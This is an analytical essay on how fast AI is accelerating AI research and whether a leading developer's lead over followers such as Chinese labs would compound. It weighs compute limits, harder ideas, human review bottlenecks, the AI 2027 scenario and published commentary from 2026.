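Followers can use public models for AI research before they can build equally good ones themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving at AI research so fast that their abilities are hard to measure. US agencies say the Chinese developer MiniMax has used Claude Code, an American coding assistant, and Chinese developers can also run open models without anyone's permission. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3, an open model, shared first place with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. Such programs make experiments faster and cheaper.

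Using AI tools that are a few months out of date puts a follower at a disadvantage, but perhaps not a large one yet. In METR's survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If the benefit grew steadily, tools that were five months out of date in March 2026 would still have given a factor of about 1.7. The disadvantage will grow if the tools start improving faster.

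The number of AI workers a developer can run may matter more than their quality. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger internal models and run them with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Kwa's conversion treats research output as

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

A follower with equally good staff but a seventh of the leader's chips would do about 42% as much research as the leader. If AI running on those same chips did all the labor, that would drop to 14%. China has plenty of skilled labor, but automation would make research labor depend on chips too. The follower would then advance more slowly than the leader did at the same level of capability, so its lag in months would grow.

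### Scarce chips and harder ideas

The same formula limits how much the leader gains, because the company needs chips to run experiments, however quickly AI proposes them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the implications of METR's result. If training compute and algorithms each account for half of the models' progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra assumes that algorithms improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers matter about equally, labor must speed up by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

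Ideas also get harder to find, so the speedup has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI now speeds up labor perhaps tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. That is much larger than Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5-fold for coding agents in the second quarter. Either AI became several times more useful within months, or something else contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks.

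A lead could stop compounding if new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and a company doubles its research effort every year. Efficiency then doubles once a year. If AI makes all of the company's researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving, the company moves ahead by 3.3 doublings and then returns to one doubling a year. Its lead is large but no longer grows. For the lead to compound, AI's contribution must grow faster than the problems get harder.

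In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's finding rules out the strongest claims that chips limit progress, since more labor has already about doubled its pace. The finding doesn't rule out a later shortage of experiments, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The best algorithms may also appear only at larger scales of training, in which case extra researchers couldn't find them without more chips.

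People also limit how much AI can speed up research. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a tenth of the original work and gets no faster, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

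### How far could it go?

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a strong feedback loop. An American company uses AI agents to speed up its research, and its Chinese rival falls behind, partly because the rival's models are weaker. The rival then steals the American model and closes most of the gap, so even in this scenario the lead depends on leaks as well as feedback. Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, and cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The extrapolated curve had risen from under 1% to 26% in half a year, so small errors in the ratings would move the date a lot.

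In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gives the faster progress since the summer as the first of two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei decide the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. That is a good reason for outside oversight, but it doesn't make the acceleration less likely to be real.

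In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They argue that changes in people and organizations, more than capability, will determine how fast AI affects the world. If so, a country's lead on benchmarks could grow for years before the country gained a comparable economic or military lead.

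They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't measure whether AI is getting better at choosing what to research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small test of that ability. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a much narrower skill than deciding which research program should get a year of a company's computing power, and a feedback loop without people would need both skills.
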